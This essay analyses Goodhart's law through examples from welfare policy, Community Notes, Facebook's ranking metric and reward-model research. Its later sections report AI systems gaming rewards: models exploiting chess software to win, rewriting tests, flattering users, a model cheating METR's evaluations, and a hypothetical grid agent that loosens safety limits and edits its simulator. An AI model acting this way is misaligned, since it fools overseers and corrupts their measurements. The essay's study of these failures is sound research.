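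Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect "normal" only in cases like the payday interviews, where the agent changes what causes the score. They call it non-causal when the agent only selects, as in the enrolment trick. A control group of similar people whom the centre didn't help would expose the enrolment trick, but it would correct for the payday interviews only if the ministry also interviewed the control group on payday.

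### When a false improvement is cheaper

An agent that can either improve something or just report an improvement will compare the effort and risk of each. As a toy case, suppose a government rewards employers for points on an inclusion score. A real point takes 10 units of effort, because the employer has to change how it recruits and promotes people, while a point that exists only in the report takes 2. The employer gains more by faking until the expected penalty (the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine) exceeds 8 units. If auditors catch one false point in ten, the fine has to be more than 80 units per point to deter faking.

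A larger reward doesn't solve this. If a point earns the employer 6 units, real improvement costs more than it earns but faking doesn't, so any rise in the score will be false. If a point earns 12 units, both are worthwhile, but faking is still more profitable because it costs less, and the reward doesn't change the difference between the two costs.

Penalties that are too low to stop faking can still lead to more real improvements when some real points cost more than others. Suppose the first real point costs 1 unit, the second 2, and so on, while faking a point always costs 2. Suppose also that employers make the real improvement when it costs the same as faking. With no penalty, an employer makes two real improvements and fakes the rest. With an expected penalty of 5 units per faked point, it makes seven.

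Wells Fargo, the American bank, had a rule that managers should interview women and ethnic-minority candidates for many well-paid jobs. In May 2022 the *New York Times* reported that, according to current and former employees, managers had interviewed such candidates for jobs they had already promised to someone else. These interviews would satisfy the rule and make the field look diverse on record, but they could not affect who was hired. The bank said that it did not tolerate such conduct, and it paused the rule the following month. The employees' accounts don't establish how common the practice was, but they show why an employer's interview figures are weaker evidence of inclusion than its appointments, which are much harder to fake.

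### When nobody cheats

Raising a score can do harm even when nobody cheats. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in a 1991 paper on workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks makes people work harder at them but can draw effort away from the rest. Their main example was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

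A small version of the model concerns a care home. Its staff put effort a into things residents notice when they answer a satisfaction survey, such as outings and meals, and effort b into things residents don't notice, such as checking medicines. The staff care about the residents, so a unit of either kind of work is worth 9 to them. The ministry adds a bonus of w for each unit of a. Effort costs the staff

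a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2

where the last term means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The staff increase each kind of effort until another unit would cost them as much as it is worth, which gives a + b/2 = 9 + w and b + a/2 = 9. The table assumes that a unit of unnoticed work does residents three times as much good as a unit of noticed work.

| Bonus (w) | Noticed work (a) | Unnoticed work (b) | Benefit to residents (a + 3b) |
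|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Noticed work triples and the residents are a quarter worse off, even though the staff work harder than before. Each unit of bonus adds 4/3 to the noticed work and takes 2/3 from the unnoticed work, so the bonus does harm if unnoticed work is more than twice as valuable per unit as noticed work, and helps if it is less than twice as valuable. As with happiness and beauty, the harm arises only because the two kinds of work compete.

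An audit would be useless here because the care home has reported nothing false. Holmström and Milgrom found that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, if the employer gets nothing of value without the unmeasured task and the worker cares only about total effort. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If they won't, the employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one task doesn't lead anyone to neglect the other.

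### Growth that the satellites missed

National income is a welfare indicator that governments calculate for themselves, and a government that wants to look successful has a reason to exaggerate it. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) looks for exaggeration by comparing official growth figures with the growth of night-time light in satellite images. Economic activity produces light, and governments can't easily alter the images.

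Martinez combined the brightness data for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with the World Bank's GDP figures and Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. He found that a given increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than elsewhere. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so if the economy grows by 2 percent, the government reports 2.7 percent. Over twenty years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 49 percent would appear to have grown by 70 percent.

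According to a press account quoted in Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Authoritarian Growth Models* (2022), Martinez assumes in his comparison that the most democratic countries report their growth accurately. If they exaggerate too, autocracies exaggerate by more than he estimates.

A more serious objection is that autocracies might produce more income per unit of light, perhaps because they depend on different industries. An early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), considers economic structure, the quality of statistical offices, urbanization and electrification, and finds that none of them explains the gap, but no such list can be complete. Timing provides better evidence, because the gap is larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid and no longer has a reason to look poor. A difference in industries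 wouldn't change with elections, though a burst of public spending before a vote might raise GDP without adding much light.

The satellite data also have weaknesses. Martinez uses an older series, and *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* cites a survey's argument that economists have been slow to adopt a newer, better one. But errors in the images would produce his result only if they differed between autocracies and democracies. Even if his estimate is right, it is an average across regimes, so it can't show that any particular government inflated its figures.

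Night-time light is such a useful indicator partly because hardly anyone rewards a government for it. If lenders began to set interest rates by brightness, governments could install street lamps to lower their rates.

### Pressure on the people who compile the index

Having an outside body compile the indicator removes one opportunity for manipulation but creates another. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports scored and ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. The scores measured welfare only indirectly, since such rules matter to ordinary people only if the rules make them more prosperous. Governments still cared a great deal about their scores.

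The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* series on 16 September 2021, after irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions (World Bank, 2021). Its board released an outside investigation the same day (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021). The irregularities concerned China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan (NorvanReports, *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*). According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), insiders at the Bank, themselves under pressure from national governments, pressured the researchers into changing their findings.

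The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation and reviewed some 80,000 documents. According to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, it found that the office of Jim Kim, then the Bank's president, had pressed, "presumably" at his direction, for a change of method to raise China's score. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2018, who later moved to the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

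The autocracies Martinez studied had to exaggerate their own statistics, but here a government could gain points without changing its own figures if it mattered enough to the researchers' employers. An index is therefore more exposed to such pressure when its publisher needs the goodwill of the countries it ranks.

### Faking agreement between opponents

A ministry that distrusts simple majorities might look for policies that opposed groups both support. Several social media companies already select text this way. On X, Community Notes volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. The notes mostly concern facts rather than moral questions, but their score is a demanding consensus indicator.

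The core of the algorithm explains each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as a sum:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice mostly runs from left to right. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score, which measures the approval that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains. X publishes a note if its score exceeds about 0.40.

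Suppose 90 raters on the left (at −0.5) all rate a note helpful (1) and 10 on the right (at 0.5) all rate it unhelpful (0). Its approval is 90 percent, but a straight line through the ratings falls from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so its value in the middle is 0.5. If 80 percent of each side approve of a second note, its line is flat at 0.8. Subtracting 0.34 for typical leniency from these middle values gives scores of about 0.16 and 0.46, before the algorithm's further adjustments. The second note passes and the first does not, even though the first has higher approval.

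This stops a faction from winning by numbers alone. But the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a coordinated group can pass for several groups that disagree. Using X's published data, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Gaming Consensus* that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure was zero for notes that raters had clearly judged unhelpful, so faked agreement can promote a mediocre note much more easily than a terrible one. Selvam and colleagues also proved that in some cases a rating of "not helpful" raises a note's score, because it tilts the fitted line.

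The researchers used simulations rather than the live platform, and they examined only the core of the algorithm, without X's other safeguards against coordinated rating. Several of them work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, so they know the system well and have an interest in its reputation. X has since added a defence. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors for, and withholds the note if that score is too different. A group that chooses which notes to rate still can't easily control whom X asks. If the platform asked 1 percent of raters, a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

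Raters can also hide agreement. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on artificial ratings for 20,000 notes. When about 20 percent of raters voted down every helpful note that leaned in one direction, the system published none of those notes, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected. If raters were polarized or chose notes by political side, as little as 5 percent could be enough. A filter removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but it stops working once there are enough saboteurs to shift the consensus. The simulation somewhat favors the saboteurs by letting them know which notes are truly helpful. It also assumes, as the algorithm does, that a single number captures a person's bias.

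Records of real ratings are consistent with such behaviour but don't establish it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 30.2 percent of 43,782 published notes later lost their status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, raters who shared its author's views supported it more, and raters with opposing views marked it down more. A campaign would produce this pattern, but so would thousands of people seeing the note for the first time and sincerely disliking it.

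A few people may be enough to change the outcome. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of raters account for about 80 percent of ratings, and that the most active raters are more polarized than the rest. Removing even a small share of these highly active raters from the data substantially changed which notes the algorithm published. A ministry that adopted policies by cross-group support would have the same problem, with more at stake, if it let people choose what to vote on. Inviting a random sample, as X now does in part, costs more and takes longer, but it makes both faked support and organized obstruction harder.

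### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed, the stream of posts that each user sees. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the change was meant to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. He cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected the change to reduce the time users spent on the site.

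The new indicator was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation for the *Wall Street Journal* based on internal documents, describe the points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or acceptance of an invitation | 30 |

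The points were then multiplied by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that, one significant comment was worth 30 likes. The published values include no deduction for hostility, so an argument could score as high as a friendly conversation.

Facebook chose these weights quickly. In an internal note reported by CNN, staff asked how the company could use rigorous research to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month". The company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and by staff fears that users would eventually leave, though it talked about this less.

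Publishers adjusted at once. Some of the advice they received was harmless. SocialNewsDesk's *Facebook's News Feed Change and Your Newsroom* told newsrooms to ask questions, reply to readers and post emotional stories that people would share. But in the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. A BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

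Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents, even though attacks were what worked.

The people who gave these accounts had something to gain from blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. The conflict over Catalan independence had also made Spanish politics more bitter, so the rise in online insults there is poor evidence about Facebook. Outside researchers found that Republican pages in the United States did better than Democratic ones after the change, but said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

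Facebook's own data scientists had such access, and their conclusions were similar to Peretti's. They thought the change did some good, because content from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than content from distant acquaintances. But the harm from the weight given to comments and reshares was greater than this benefit. Misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Many users the company surveyed in summer 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse. The change still succeeded by the company's commercial measures, because it slowed the fall in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day.

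The most specific repair the staff proposed concerned "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. Facebook reduced it for political and health information in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that this led to less false content. An internal document proposed removing the reshare part of it for all content, partly because the software that recognized political posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk. Zuckerberg was reluctant. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote after briefing him that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI as a sign of users' well-being, and was now using it to decide whether to make a change meant to improve the platform's health.

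In public, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that partisan division in America had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimization in some ways and that Facebook had a team to deal with it. The company told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since it had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that a significant amount of research lay behind it. Stone's point is true but answers a stronger charge than the one the data scientists had made. They had said that the change rewarded anger, which can be so even if most of the anger has other causes. (Whether a heated political argument is a failure of meaningful interaction or an example of it depends on one's view of what "meaningful" should include.)

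The parties wanted votes, and Facebook had not hired them to raise MSI. They learned what the feed selected and supplied it, which fits adversarial misalignment. But Facebook did want publishers to respond to the new ranking, and gave them more readers when they did, which is closer to a cobra effect. Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction is hard to apply when being selected by the platform is itself the reward.

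### Is "adversarial" a kind of failure?

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the adversarial category belongs with the others and objects that it is too broad to be very useful. The taxonomy defines the regressional and extremal types, and perhaps the causal one, by statistics, but it defines the adversarial type by the presence of agents. The post argues that this makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap or that none is missing. The critic later accepted the mixed definitions because no single formalism seems to cover Goodhart's law, but still found the adversarial category too broad and suggested some ways to subdivide it. In one subdivision, the outcome that earns the most reward is the wrong one. In another, the right outcome earns the most, but the reward pushes people the wrong way at some point before they reach it. In a third, the agent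 finds it easier to deceive whoever sets the reward than to do the work, as when an AI system tampers with its own score.

The same post wouldn't count regressional failure as an instance of the slogan at all. Choosing basketball players by height won't find the best player, but tall players are still better on average, so selecting for height hasn't made it a worse measure. The objection is fair, but it matters less to a ministry, which will be disappointed by its chosen policy either way.

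Agreement has proved hard to classify. In an online discussion of how agreement can mislead you about whether you are right, one contributor considered the fact that people agree more with the powerful. He called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. Asking who does what resolves the difficulty, though all three failures can occur at one meeting. If courtiers flatter a minister to win favours, the failure is adversarial, and the remedy is a secret ballot. If the minister uses her rank to win assent, the failure is causal, and the remedy is for her to keep quiet until the others have spoken. If she merely counts agreement among people who already depend on her, her power introduces error into the count. That failure is regressional, and the remedy is to ask people outside the department.

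Manheim answered the critic along similar lines. He argued that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He added that some cases are tragedies of the commons, in which each person's reasonable choice damages something they all share, so the agents need not be a regulator and its subordinates. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* builds on an earlier framework of causal diagrams and sorts the causes of such failures into structure, function and randomness.

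Adversarial failures are worth treating as a separate category, even if they always work through the other mechanisms, because opponents react to remedies. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. A correction for survey noise keeps working because the noise doesn't change in response. But if the ministry starts comparing job centres' clients with a control group, the centres have a reason to find out how it chooses the group, and the ministry will have to keep checking.

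## Which failures grow with stronger optimization and unfamiliar situations

A ministry can optimize harder for its life-satisfaction target by hiring better analysts, gaining new powers or attaching more money to the target. Each of these changes may cause different failures, so a warning against optimizing "too hard" is of little use until we know what has increased.

### Four meanings of "more optimization"

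The ministry might choose among more options, such as ten thousand proposals instead of a hundred. It might gain more ways to act, such as the power to redesign the survey or move people between towns. The stakes might rise for those it measures, for example if a charity's survival comes to depend on its score. Or a more capable optimizer might take over, such as an AI system that replaces a junior official and finds plans no official would have thought of.

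One simple hypothesis is that each change would increase a different failure. More options would increase regressional failure, more ways to act would increase causal failure, higher stakes would increase adversarial failure, and a more capable optimizer would increase extremal failure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a related claim in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. They say that the four failures start to appear at roughly successive levels of optimization power, from lowest to highest in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. But they treat optimization power as a single quantity, so their order doesn't tell us which of the four changes is responsible.

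Regressional failure does grow with the number of options. With a reliability of 0.6, the winner's shortfall nearly doubled when the pool grew from 100 policies to a million. But a longer search also produced extremal failure in Garrabrant's circle of possible policies, once it went beyond about a thousand. The kind of failure depends on whether the added options resemble the ones already checked. Demski and Garrabrant compare this with the difference between interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them. Another nine thousand proposals from ordinary local councils would mostly add noise, while nine thousand from people who had studied the scoring formula could lead the ministry to choose a policy unlike any it had checked before.

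Each new power creates another opportunity for causal failure because it is another way to raise the score. But causal failure doesn't require much power. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Similarly, a ministry can raise its life satisfaction score by moving a question on a form. New powers can also cause extremal failure by letting the ministry take resources from goods that nobody measures. However, a ministry that can run randomized trials can find out which ways of raising the score advance the goal, so more power sometimes reduces causal failure.

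The link between stakes and adversarial failure is the best supported. The managers at Wells Fargo needed only a reason, not special skill, to interview people for jobs that were already taken. Demski and Garrabrant put adversarial failure last in their order, which doesn't fit cases like this, but they have a different kind of adversary in mind. An agent that wants to manipulate a test may wait until the test is over, and a search through a rich enough set of possibilities will eventually turn up some that are themselves strategic. For instance, a ministry that looks through enough contractors will find one whose real talent is winning contracts, even if the stakes don't rise.

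The effect of a more capable optimizer is harder to test on governments because nobody can observe G. AI researchers have tested it by building an artificial goal.

### A reward model under pressure

Developers commonly train language models with reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how real quality changes as a system pursues these scores harder. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead and defined its "gold" score as the goal. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The score from one of these smaller models was the indicator.

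Gao and colleagues raised the indicator in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, which is pure selection. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjusted the language model so that it wrote higher-scoring answers, which is closer to intervention. With both methods, the indicator kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

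To describe the curves they needed a measure of how far optimization had gone. They used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different the optimized answers are from the original model's answers as a whole. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, counted from its starting level, then follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

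R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α governs the early gain and β the rate at which it wears away. Both numbers depend on the method and on the reward model. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
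| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Choosing from a million answers is worse than choosing from a hundred, but still better than taking the first answer. The gain would disappear only at about 200 billion answers. Selection over-optimizes slowly because the distance grows slowly with the number of answers.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

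They also compared their results with Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. If regressional failure were the only problem, and the noise were normal or very small, the gold score would always rise with the indicator, at a rate equal to the reliability. They therefore take the gap between the indicator's slope and α as the regressional part. Since the gold score eventually fell, there had to be another cause. They expect this to be mainly extremal failure, which they link to β. Optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the model's judgments of them become unreliable. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better at some greater length.

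Causal failure would look much like regressional failure in these curves. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and padding then raises the score without adding information. Gao and colleagues did not expect any adversarial failure, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. They warned that their formulas might break down for models capable of such manipulation.

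This mapping is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment didn't test it. Nobody varied the noise while holding everything else fixed, and the example of answer length appears under both extremal and causal failure. The gold score also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they really want. A ministry running the same experiment would measure how far a cheap survey diverges from an expensive one, while assuming that the expensive one measures welfare.

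The formulas suggest that retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimization would reduce part of the problem. If researchers do this k times, α and β stay constant, and the distances add up, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by βd ln k. Retraining does not change the part of the shortfall that Gao and colleagues call regressional. A ministry that regularly rechecks what its scores mean should likewise expect fewer extremal failures, but because of ordinary noise, the policies it selects will still turn out worse than their scores predicted.

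Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the indicator and the gold score was nearly the same. They infer that the larger model did not apply more optimization power to the reward model. Because they tried only two sizes, this is weak evidence against the idea that capability makes Goodhart effects worse. It does suggest that starting with better options should be distinguished from being better at finding flaws in the score.

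### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

More recent AI systems can find such flaws. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. Once the models had inferred that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

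Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort such behaviour into four levels. A system may exaggerate surface features that tend to earn approval, such as length or flattery, or invent reasoning to accompany an answer it reached by a shortcut. It may also exploit the weaknesses of whatever judges it, or tamper with its environment, for example by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. They argue that systems move up these levels as they become more capable. As evidence, they describe a test of twelve models in which the larger ones flattered users more, apparently because they were better at working out what a user believed.

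Their survey overstates some of its evidence. It presents the 2022 curves as proof of Goodhart's law and the eventual decline as "a structural guarantee", but the curves were fitted to a single artificial set-up. The four levels also mix capability with opportunity. A chatbot that can only write text cannot rewrite test files, however capable it is, so some of the apparent escalation may come from developers giving newer systems more ways to act.

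In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, tried and failed to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

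METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, for which R&D World reported a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the highest estimate, a horizon of 270 hours, is far beyond anything METR could check it against.

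This is closest to adversarial failure, though a system could learn to cheat through training without having aims in any rich sense. One model's record doesn't establish that cheating rises with capability, since models also differ in how their developers train them. METR could count only the cheating it detected, so a model that cheated more skilfully might have looked more honest. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so it may leave things out, but the finding was unflattering to OpenAI.

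The neat pairing of changes with failures therefore survives only in part:

| Failure | What makes it grow | Does the goal itself fall? | What novelty adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | More options and noisier scores | Usually not; it rises by less than the score, unless errors are heavy-tailed or worst where life is worst | There is no record from which to estimate the noise |
| Extremal | Options unlike those anyone has checked, whether a long search, new powers or a capable optimizer finds them | Often, after rising at first | It can break the relation even at ordinary scores |
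| Causal | More ways to change the score, though one weak way is enough | Not necessarily; it may stay where it was while the score rises | There are routes to the score that nobody has tested |
| Adversarial | Higher stakes, and agents who are better at raising scores than the ministry is at checking them | It can, even without cheating, if people neglect unmeasured work | Nobody yet knows how people will exploit the rules |

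The table has no separate row for a more capable optimizer because greater capability can worsen any of the four failures. It can also reduce them if the ministry uses that capability to check scores. An indicator can fail in an unfamiliar situation even when nobody is optimizing, and strong optimization is dangerous partly because it creates unfamiliar situations.

### When one wrong value is enough

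*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) bears on how accurate an indicator must be before someone can safely optimize it without limit. The researchers study an agent whose values are almost the same as people's. They call the agent's value function catastrophic if optimizing it without limit is certain to reduce human value to the lowest level possible in that world, whatever the starting point and optimization method.

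Their smallest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Each train can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three out of four outcomes, but it ranks the crash highest. One of the paper's theorems generalizes this to any finite set of possible world states, provided that people value some states above others and regard none as perfect. If the agent is allowed to be wrong about even one state, its value function can be catastrophic. A test that allows an error rate of one state in a million therefore doesn't rule out catastrophe if there are only a million states.

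Catastrophe takes more errors if people regard some states as perfect. An agent that ranks even one perfect state as highly as people do might end up there, so a terrible outcome is no longer certain. To be catastrophic, the agent's values must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other, assuming that people assign at least three different values to states. In a world of 1,000 states with 200 perfect ones, that takes 201 errors instead of one. A society that would be fully satisfied with many different futures is therefore harder to ruin in this way than one that would accept only the best.

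The error causes harm only under strong optimization. Cross and colleagues multiply the probability of each state by e^(k × the agent's value for that state), then rescale the results to sum to 1, so k represents optimizing power. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 states, all equally likely at the start. Of these, 900 are worth 0.5, 99 are worth 0.9, and one is a disaster worth 0 that the agent wrongly values at 1.

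| Optimizing power (k) | Chance of disaster | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 15 | 4% | 0.85 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

Moderate optimization makes people much better off, since most of the states the agent prefers really are good.

When states vary continuously, some catastrophic value functions pass the test however strict it is. The proof constructs one by adding a narrow spike to people's own values so that the worst state scores highest. If the spike is narrow enough, the function passes any test that tolerates a small chance of disagreement, but unlimited optimization still selects the worst state.

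Cross and colleagues also consider Neth's objection that earlier models studied only indicators that omit some good, whereas an indicator might include every good but weight them wrongly. They prove that optimizing a wrongly weighted indicator can reduce human value to a given level or below exactly when some state on the frontier, where nobody can increase one good without reducing another, is worth no more than that. In their example, the indicator for an AI system that runs a restaurant includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the system can still end up maximizing meals and sacrificing satisfaction completely.

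In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, equal weights gave the best total, 6.64. If the ministry weights happiness twice as heavily as beauty, the true total falls to 6.47. At four times the weight it is 6, and at nineteen times or more all the beauty is gone and the total is 4.25. Moderate errors in the weights of a composite welfare index therefore do little harm when resources limit the options in this way. With a differently shaped frontier, a small error could matter a great deal.

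These theorems prove that harmful value functions exist, but not how likely anyone is to end up with one. Calculating that probability would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce, which the model used by Cross and colleagues leaves out. A value function that matches ours everywhere except for a spike at the worst possible world would be strange for any training process to produce, and they acknowledge that it isn't particularly natural. Still, the theorems show that testing an indicator on ordinary cases, however thoroughly, can't by itself make unlimited optimization safe.

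### Why a limited optimizer can do well

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make a stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about objectives that depend only on outcomes and that designers fix in advance. Under their assumptions, a capable enough agent pursuing such an objective will cause a catastrophe unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want.

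In this model, an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of two outcomes. In the first, an untrained robot moves its joints at random, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot pursues a random objective and might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in. Incompetence is therefore fairly safe in this model, and the danger comes from competently pursuing the wrong objective.

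Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about the designers' values:

information ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

Here v is the safety threshold and ε is roughly the value that a capable agent would achieve with an irrelevant objective. For each possible outcome, there is some probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these probabilities is p. The factor 1/p arises because the designers need to describe a long list of safe outcomes, since any one of them will probably turn out to be unattainable.

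The theorem doesn't establish that the minimum is large. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the formula to give terabytes per outcome, ε would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. Such a small ε is more plausible than it sounds, because almost all conceivable arrangements of matter would be worthless to us.

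The assumptions are easier to question. The theorem treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so knowing that one is terrible doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human values are more connected than that, which is why a short instruction like "Keep the air breathable" can exclude a vast number of terrible futures at once. A second theorem groups similar outcomes together but still assumes the groups are independent. The main theorem also assumes that what is attainable is unrelated to what people value, although people have spent thousands of years making the things they value easier to attain.

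Their example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid doesn't depend on these assumptions. The designers reward it for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a reading becomes dangerous, so the agent relaxes the limits and then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they thought of them, but they can't list every such trick beforehand, and a more capable agent will find more of them.

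The same paper proves a more encouraging result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. The result concerns an agent that starts with an even mix of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment. The agent moves towards policies that score better on the indicator, but pays a penalty for moving far from the mix. However little information the designers can provide, some indicator and some level of optimization pressure will make this agent do better on average than any uninformed policy. The only requirement is that the starting policies sometimes differ in their real value. A crude indicator can help to choose among ordinary policies even if it would be disastrous as the only guide to unusual ones. This too is an existence result, and it doesn't identify the right indicator or amount of pressure.

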